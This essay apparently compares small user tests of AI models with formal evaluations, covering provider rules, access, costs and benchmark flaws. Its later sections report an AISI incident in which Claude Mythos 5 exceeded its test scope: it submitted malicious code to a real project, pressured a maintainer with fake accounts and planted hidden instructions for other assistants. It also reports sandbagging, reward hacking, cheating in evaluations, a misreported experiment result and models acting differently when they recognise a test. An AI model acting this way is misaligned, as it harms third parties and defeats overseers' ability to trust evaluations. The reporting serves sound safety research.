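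Anthropic's commercial terms allow it to suspend an API customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the rules. The company promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer, but accepts no liability for lost data. Anyone running a long experiment should therefore save each answer to their computer as it arrives.

### Asking a model how it reasoned

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. ChatGPT showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the original. OpenAI then emailed some users who had asked the model about its reasoning, telling them to stop and warning that they could lose access to the model. Marco Figueroa, who managed a bug bounty programme for generative AI at Mozilla, received one of these emails. Others reported that merely using the phrase "reasoning trace" had triggered a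 warning.

OpenAI had said at launch that it wanted to monitor the reasoning for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. This required the model to be free to write what it was "thinking", so OpenAI didn't want to train the reasoning to comply with its policies, and it didn't want to show users the unfiltered result. It also cited competitive advantage as a reason for hiding the reasoning.

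OpenAI's current rule is more specific than those emails. It forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" through unauthorised access, reverse engineering or bypassing safeguards. A plain question about how the model reached an answer doesn't obviously fit that description, but persistent attempts to recover the hidden text do. OpenAI now stresses the danger of copying, arguing that another model trained on its models' outputs can gain their capabilities without their safeguards.

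Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning, and says that withholding it prevents misuse. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a different model summarizes the reasoning, and most of the newer Claude models return the summary only if the customer asks for it. Several newer models may refuse if someone asks them to include their reasoning in the answer.

The amount of reasoning is easier to check. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes a field in each response that gives the number of reasoning tokens. A user who suspects that Claude has started to reason less, as Vanik did, can now compare those counts on the same prompts instead of estimating them from encrypted text. The counts don't measure the quality of the reasoning.

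A customer can't fully repeat the experiment that checked whether models mentioned hints in their reasoning on Claude Fable 5.2, because customers see only a summary of its reasoning. If the summary didn't mention the hint, either Claude or the model that wrote the summary could have left it out. A tester also can't reliably check whether a model reached the right answer for a bad reason, or behaved well because it suspected a test.

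The argument about copying has some force, because a written solution to a hard problem is more useful for training a rival model than the final answer alone. A company that collected millions of these solutions could save a lot of work. The argument is a much weaker reason to refuse a researcher who wants 200 examples and has signed an agreement not to train on them.

Withholding log probabilities involves a similar trade-off. Log probabilities give a copier more information per request, and Carlini used them to measure hidden dimensions, but they are also very useful to honest testers. For example, if a model that answers without reasoning gives a token a 1% probability, one request with log probabilities can show this approximately. Estimating it to within 0.2 percentage points from repeated answers takes about 10,000 runs, which costs $100 at one cent per run.

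### Experiments that newer models reject

Some useful experiments now produce an error message. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 don't let customers turn reasoning off, so a tester can't measure how much it helps by comparing answers with and without it. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an older setting that made Claude reason on every request, with a target number of reasoning tokens, but Claude 4.7 and later models reject it. Testers can still compare low and max effort, but effort, the remaining control, doesn't guarantee that Claude will reason, so both sets of answers may include some with no reasoning.

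Claude 4.6 and later models also don't allow a customer to write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Anthropic's fix for Claude 2.1 in the hidden-sentence test relied on starting the reply this way. A tester who suspected a similar problem in a current Claude model would have to put an instruction in the prompt instead, which might not work as well.

Experiments on saved conversations have become harder too. Newer Claude models return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the script sends back with the next request. If the tester has changed the system prompt or an earlier message, the blocks after that point fail a check and the API may reject the request. This would affect adding Claude Code's brevity rule to the system prompt halfway through a project to test its effect. The tester could put the rule in a new message at the end instead, though that would be a slightly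 different test.

A tester who reruns someone else's published conversation may get a different result because the model no longer has its earlier reasoning. Reasoning blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. In any other account, the API drops them without returning an error, so the model receives its earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them.

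OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require customers to use the API as the documentation describes, so looking for undocumented settings isn't a solution for its customers.

### Models a customer can't reach

Individuals can't buy access to the models that companies use internally before release, or to versions without safeguards. Anthropic has also restricted some finished models. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. It gave them access so that they could secure their software. Anthropic's public documentation lists the settings Mythos Preview accepts, but most people can't send it a prompt.

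What a user can learn about a restricted model by testing a public one depends on what the two share. Claude Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, so the two probably write similar essays. Fable 5's cybersecurity scores are a poor guide to Mythos 5's abilities, because Fable 5's classifiers interfere. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the public couldn't use any version of that model. A hobbyist who found that the Claude model available to the public that month couldn't exploit a software flaw learned nothing about whether Mythos Preview could.

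A public model's successes are better evidence of what the company's internal models can do than its failures are. If the public model can solve a problem, a stronger internal model probably can too. But a failure may only mean that the public model is older or that a safeguard blocked the answer. Refusing every request about weapons doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge, because a version without the refusal training might answer them all.

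Propensities are less predictable, and an internal model may behave better or worse than the public one. A company may give an internal model different instructions, more tools and access to its own code. A thousand conversations in which a public chatbot never deceives its users are therefore weak evidence about how an internal model behaves while working on its own for a week.

### Credits and permission

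Researcher programmes help mainly with cost. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in API credits, enough to pay for Castillo's experiment twelve times, and Anthropic has offered free credits for safety research. Credits alone don't give researchers access to hidden reasoning or restricted models, or permission to attack safeguards.

Anthropic also runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, which can give eligible applicants access with adjusted safeguards. These are more useful for a security researcher whose legitimate prompts keep triggering a classifier, but they cover only certain subjects, and Anthropic chooses who qualifies.

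In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' terms discouraged good-faith safety research because researchers feared bans or lawsuits, and that the companies' own access programmes could favour sympathetic researchers. They asked companies for a safe harbour made up of two commitments. The first was not to sue people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. The second was to protect those people's accounts, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies choose researchers, and by giving suspended researchers reasons and a fair appeal.

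As of late 2026, the general policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still require advance permission to try to defeat a model's safeguards, with no general exception for good-faith attempts. Both companies allow appeals. US law offers limited help. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but tests for bias or bad advice don't clearly count as security research. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI bias and other harmful outputs. A company could still close someone's account even if the law fully exempted their testing.

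### Reporting a flaw

Longpre and a larger group returned to the problem in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They noted that a flaw in one model often affects others, so a researcher who reports it to only one company may leave the rest exposed. They proposed a standard report form, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and a shared centre to pass reports to everyone affected.

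The standard form is the easiest part for an individual to adopt. A report that includes the exact model, settings, prompts and number of failed runs lets the company try to reproduce the failure, whereas a screenshot may show an answer that the model gives only once in a thousand runs.

Anthropic invites users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or through a button in its products. This covers much more than traditional security flaws, as Longpre and colleagues wanted. But the reports go only to Anthropic, which doesn't promise in the invitation to reply or to protect someone who broke the rules to find the flaw.

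### The European code

The strongest written commitments are in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

For models that could pose large-scale risks, the Code asks companies to give enough independent external evaluators free access to the most capable public version. It also calls for access to the model's reasoning, where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not use legal or technical means to retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing the results. The evaluators must meet conditions, such as not misusing private data or endangering the public. A company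 can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed, but it doesn't cover everyone with an API key. Companies publish their criteria for choosing evaluators, and can set stricter ones for access to the model's reasoning and less protected versions. They can also withhold access if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. An individual with a good idea and an $80 budget would probably still need an institution's help to get access.

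### The case against wider access

The main objection to a broad safe harbour is that an attack and a good-faith test can use identical prompts. If a company had to leave an account open whenever the owner claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. To address this, Longpre and colleagues proposed protecting only people who follow disclosure rules, and involving outside bodies in choosing researchers or reviewing bans. This would help people who register first, but would do little for someone who finds a flaw by accident and explores it for an evening before contacting anyone.

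Giving researchers access to a model without safeguards is riskier than protecting them from a ban. Anyone who steals a researcher's account gets the same model. People can also use a published result as instructions, even if the researcher meant it as a warning. It makes sense for providers to check identities, limit the subject of the tests and monitor the account, although these measures exclude many capable independent testers.

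Wider reporting also creates work for the companies that receive the reports. A company that rewards or promises to answer every report will get many duplicates and many failures that nobody can reproduce, and AI makes such reports easier to write. Requiring testers to include their prompts, settings and number of runs would filter out some of these reports and add little extra work for serious testers.

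None of these objections justifies leaving the rules vague. OpenAI could explain what it means by "unsolicited safety testing", with examples, without giving anyone access to a more dangerous model. A tester who wants to send 100 ordinary medical questions and publish the bad answers would then know whether they could lose their account for it.

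## How small user tests compare with formal capability evaluation

Clearer rules would let individuals run more tests, but those tests would still differ from the evaluations that AI companies and government institutes rely on. A formal evaluation usually informs a decision, such as whether to release a model or which safeguards it needs, and the amount of evidence needed depends on that decision. A dozen saved prompts may be enough for a programmer choosing a coding assistant, who can switch next month if the choice is wrong. A company that wrongly concludes that its model can't help people break into computer networks may be unable to undo the harm, so its evaluators have to try much harder to make the model succeed.

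### From the question to the published result

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers setting the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Individuals can follow much of this advice for free, starting by writing down what the test should measure before they run it.

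A user testing how well a model does their own job may be the best person to write the tasks, but wider claims need tasks from more people. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The team worked with 14 specialist data companies to write them.

The score also needs a human baseline, because 60% could be far above or far below what a professional would get. If 20 professionals spend five hours each at $60 an hour, the baseline costs $6,000, or 75 times what Castillo spent on his pelican test. Even institutions sometimes estimate human performance instead of measuring it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduces MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing their source code. Epoch estimates that the hardest would take an engineer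 weeks to months. Individual users can do their own test tasks, but the baseline then comes from only one person.

Anyone can try several prompts to elicit a model's abilities, but letting an agent work for long enough can be expensive. AISI reports that raising the usual caps on computing power changes both an agent's measured capability and how fast the leading models seem to improve. A tester who stops an agent after spending $5 may record a failure when the agent would have succeeded with another $50.

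AISI found cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations, so scoring an agent requires checking how it got its answer as well as whether the answer is correct. This means reading transcripts, and one person can read 50 in a weekend but not 5,000.

An individual can use the same statistical methods as an institution, since the formulas are free. Another NIST report from 2026 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Users can apply the same distinction when deciding whether to include the variation between prompts. AISI also offers optstop, a free tool that keeps running tasks where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This is much safer than stopping when a difference becomes statistically significant, because the rule doesn't depend on which model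 is ahead.

Individuals can even report their tests more fully than institutions. Castillo published every drawing, whereas an institution may have to withhold tasks that are dangerous or that it wants to reuse. Many benchmarks are also poorly documented. When Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026, it verified one, found three flawed and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

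### How much access an evaluator needs

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which is the ability to send prompts and read answers. White-box access also lets an evaluator use the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the company built and tested the model, such as its training data and the results of internal tests.

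A black-box tester can find only the failures their prompts trigger. An evaluator with access to the weights can calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a harmful answer, so they rely much less on guesswork. They can also train the model further. If a small amount of training makes a model explain how to build a weapon, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, and testers couldn't see it because the model refused to answer. Casper and colleagues add that companies could let auditors run these methods on company servers without giving them the weights.

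In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that rate its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team with only API access failed. One failed team is weak evidence that API access alone is too little to find such a problem, and the training data may have helped the other teams more than the weights did.

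AISI ran a similar exercise with models it had trained to hide their abilities. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training the models on correct demonstrations restored their full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't hiding anything, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding its abilities. White-box access therefore helped measure what the models could do but didn't reliably identify which ones were underperforming on purpose.

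Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued instead, in 2024, that auditors should get at least black-box access, because it protects trade secrets and makes audits easier to standardise. They thought any further access should depend on what the auditor has to show. This seems right for many audits. Someone checking whether a bank's chatbot gives the correct fees would gain little from access to the model's weights. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the claim is that a model can't do something, since the weights allow a much more thorough search for a counterexample.

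### Epoch grades its own work

An evaluation can also be demanding without any special access. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six models on its own work and graded the results by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch calculates from many benchmarks. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task.

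An October round of the same evaluation had 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines the score as the share of Epoch's requirements for an employee's work that the model's work meets. At 100%, Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of their work.

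API testers would recognize an error GPT-6 Astra made when it had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the blanks as a key finding about what those models could do. An automatic check for a clear finding would have passed this result. It took someone who understood the experiment to see that the blanks came from a mistake in the setup.

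The more the 17-point gap between the two models varies from task to task, the less certain it is. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks. If the gap had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval would include zero.

Epoch's choice of tasks also helps explain why no model passed any of them. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. As with Yang's collection of prompts that a model had failed, removing what models can already do makes the test more useful for tracking what they still can't do, but lowers the average score.

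Other evaluations rank the same models differently. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering. Two models can also tie on Epoch's overall index and still be far apart on the work a particular person needs done. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the index by subject and gives the earlier GPT-6 Astra 170 for maths but 164 for software, where Fable 5.1 had 167.

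For its evaluation, Epoch AI mainly needed people who know what good work looks like and have time to grade it. If grading each output takes an hour, six models and 11 tasks take 66 hours. LLM judges would have been a poor substitute, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. The evaluation grew out of a much smaller one, in which one Epoch researcher tried to get AI agents to do his job. Epoch called that a "subjective AI evaluation on realistic tasks", and anyone with a paid account could copy it.

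### AISI replays an attack

A paid account would have been of little use for the investigation that AISI published in October 2026. It followed a cybersecurity test in which AISI gave models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters to find out what they could do (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). The models were supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

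During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added to the summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

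With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. When it continued the task instead, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs (95% interval 4% to 30%). The model had the same summary whether it was answering the question or continuing the task, so missing information can't explain the difference between what it said and what it did. A test that only asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would be wrong would have produced reassuring answers.

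The researchers then built 100 new scenarios to test whether the problem was more general. In each, they gave the model a security task with a defined target and a summary of failed attempts, then recorded whether it tried to attack someone else. The last column of the table gives the main reason found in the model's reasoning when it did not complete an attack.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
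|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The bottom two models both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. A paying customer would have trouble telling the two models apart, because the evidence is in reasoning that OpenAI and Anthropic don't show to customers.

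The investigation also needed transcripts of the original incident, a model available only to selected organisations, and versions of all the models without cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic and AISI agreed on terms that let a few researchers at each organisation read the unredacted transcripts. But AISI lacked information about how the models had been trained, so its suggestion that training had favoured completing tasks over respecting limits remains a hypothesis.

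### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a test, which could distort the results of AISI's scenarios in either direction. If it works out that the internet is simulated, it may attack because nobody can get hurt, and so look more dangerous than it is. It may also hold back because it has worked out that someone is testing its behaviour, which would make it look safer than it is.

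In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% is hard to interpret. The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement is real. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, yet when the researchers asked it afterwards what the test was for, it identified the purpose 45% of the time. Counting spontaneous remarks can therefore miss much of what a model can work out.

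More realistic tests are harder for models to recognize. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built a test that models couldn't reliably distinguish from real use, though the paper still lists test recognition as a limitation. An agent that can explore its environment can find more clues. When AISI put an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite AISI's precautions.

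Informal prompts avoid being recognized as tests only if they look like ordinary requests. A question copied from a user's own work probably does, but a request to draw a pelican on a bicycle doesn't, and neither does the sentence about sandwiches that Kamradt placed among essays on startups. In March 2024, Anthropic ran a similar test with a sentence about pizza toppings. Claude 3 Opus found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it to check whether it was paying attention. A single neatly worded question sent through the API with no system prompt could also look like a test. Repeating the question in 50 separate calls gives the model no further clue, because it normally can't see the other calls.

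Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters less for many capability tests, since knowing this doesn't help it solve a problem it is unable to solve. It could deliberately do badly, but that is unlikely to explain a wrong answer about a spreadsheet. For propensities, a tester can make the same request in an ordinary conversation and in an obvious exam, then compare the model's behaviour. They can also copy AISI's method and ask the model at the end what the conversation was for, which takes one more API call.

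### What formal evaluations cost

TechCrunch reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis spent $2,767 running OpenAI's o1 on seven benchmarks in 2025. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens on the company's nine suites in November 2026. At $40 per million, the output alone would cost $11,000. That was almost four times the median for competing systems, so most models are much cheaper to test.

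Testing agents costs more because they work for longer. The 2025 agent figure in the table comes from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project that ran nine models on nine benchmarks.

| Test | Cost |
|---|---|
| Castillo's pelican test (2026) | $80 for 1,008 drawings, including judging |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) | About $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or $1.84 each |
| Many software engineering benchmarks (2026) | Capped at about $1 to $10 per task |
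| Artificial Analysis suites, Fable 5.2 (2026) | $26.54 per task |
| One of the largest MirrorCode tasks (2026) | $2,600 for one run lasting 19 days |

Castillo's $80 would pay for about 3% of that MirrorCode run. But a more expensive test isn't necessarily more precise. Eight successes in ten runs would give the same wide interval, 49% to 94%, whether each run cost $2,600, for a total of $26,000, or one cent. An individual who asks short questions can afford a much larger sample than an institute that tests tasks requiring weeks of work.

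These prices cover only the models' own work, and in some evaluations the agents also run experiments that cost money. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents trying to invent a new training method used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. A speaker in a discussion published by Epoch AI also pointed out that tasks the best models can't already do become more expensive to write as the models improve.

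### Inspect and Petri

Free software has closed part of the gap. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 83% of respondents were interested in tools that would make their own testing more structured or automated. Inspect, which AISI released in 2024, provides much of that structure and automation. The user supplies a set of questions, a way of answering them (such as a single call or an agent with tools) and a way of scoring the answers. Inspect then runs the questions, repeats each one as often as requested, and logs every response. It can also run a model's code in a sandbox. Castillo's test, with 48 prompts, three repeats and seven models, would fit this format easily. AISI also provides dozens of ready-made evaluations and Inspect Scout, a companion tool for analysing transcripts.

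Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests behaviour over longer interactions. The user describes a situation in a few sentences, such as an accountant's AI assistant finding evidence of fraud. An auditor model plays the other people and makes up the results of any tool calls, while the model under test responds. A judge model scores the transcript. This lets one person try 100 situations in an evening without writing a simulation for each. AISI used its own version of Petri for the replays, and Claude Opus 5 was the auditor in the 100 scenarios.

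But the details the auditor invents can reveal that the scenario is a test. In one of AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid, and a valid certificate is very hard for a language model to fake. The judge's scores also need checking by hand, as Castillo's did, and running three models uses more tokens than running one.

Neither tool shows hidden reasoning, turns off classifiers, or supplies human baselines or expert graders, and using one doesn't give the user permission to attack safeguards. Documenting a run well doesn't make up for a badly chosen task, although the log makes the problem easier for someone else to notice.

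### Flaws in formal evaluations

Published benchmarks leak into training data more easily than private lists of prompts do. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school maths problems to match a popular benchmark, and some models scored up to eight percentage points lower on them than on the original. The scores of the leading models of the time hardly dropped. Contamination is therefore a reason to check a score with new questions, but not to dismiss every old benchmark.

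Benchmarks also favour work that a program can grade. MirrorCode works because a script can compare the rebuilt program's output with the original's, but there is no equally simple check for whether a chart communicates its point. A narrow set of tasks can miss faults that users notice, as Anthropic's evaluations did with Claude Code. The distinction between formal and informal tests is not fixed either. Kamradt's hidden-sentence test began as one person's experiment, and companies later used versions of it to advertise their models.

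Developers have an interest in the scores they publish. The software company MindStudio criticised a chart from the launch of GPT-6 Astra that showed the model scoring 99.9% on an interactive reasoning benchmark, next to older models tested under less favourable conditions. Astra used an adapter that kept its reasoning between steps. The adapter may fairly reflect how people use Astra, but the chart then compares setups as well as models.

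Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known this. AISI depends on companies for access, which they could withdraw. It was also investigating an incident that its own open internet connection had made possible. It has shared the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluator. This is a better safeguard than a promise of impartiality because METR can check AISI's conclusions against the evidence.

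### Pooling votes

A public voting arena combines thousands of very small informal tests. On LMArena, the best known, a visitor enters a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, the probability that people prefer A to B is:

*P(A beats B) = 1 / [1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400)]*

A model is expected to win 50% of its matchups against an equally rated model and 64% against one rated 100 points lower. Pooling votes reduces noise. With 100 votes between two evenly matched models, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 10,000 it is about one. Pooled votes may still not separate models that perform similarly. The marketing company Improvado reported in 2026 that LMArena's ranking of agents put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of GPT-6 Astra, but with overlapping error bars.

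Collecting more votes doesn't correct for bias in who votes and what they ask. Suppose 70% of prompts are casual chat, where people prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, and 30% are hard programming questions, where they prefer A 35% of the time. A wins 52.5% of all votes and ranks first, although programmers should choose B. A million more votes from the same mix of visitors and prompts would only make the 52.5% figure more precise. Voters also can't always tell whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that sounds confident and is attractively formatted may win.

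Companies can raise their ratings on LMArena, where users vote on models' answers, by privately testing many versions and choosing the one with the highest rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 versions this way before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest rating among them will be about two standard errors too high on average. New votes after the release would correct that error, but the company would still benefit from having picked the version that best suits voters' taste. The Llama 4 model that took second place in April 2025 was an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation. The version that people could download ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

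Voters can also cheat. Hiding the models' names offers limited protection, because their answers have recognisable patterns, such as which numbers they give when asked for a random one. In 2025, researchers identified the model behind an answer more than 95% of the time. They estimated from simulations that about a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's position on the leaderboard, unless the site used defences such as requiring a login or limiting how often each person can vote.
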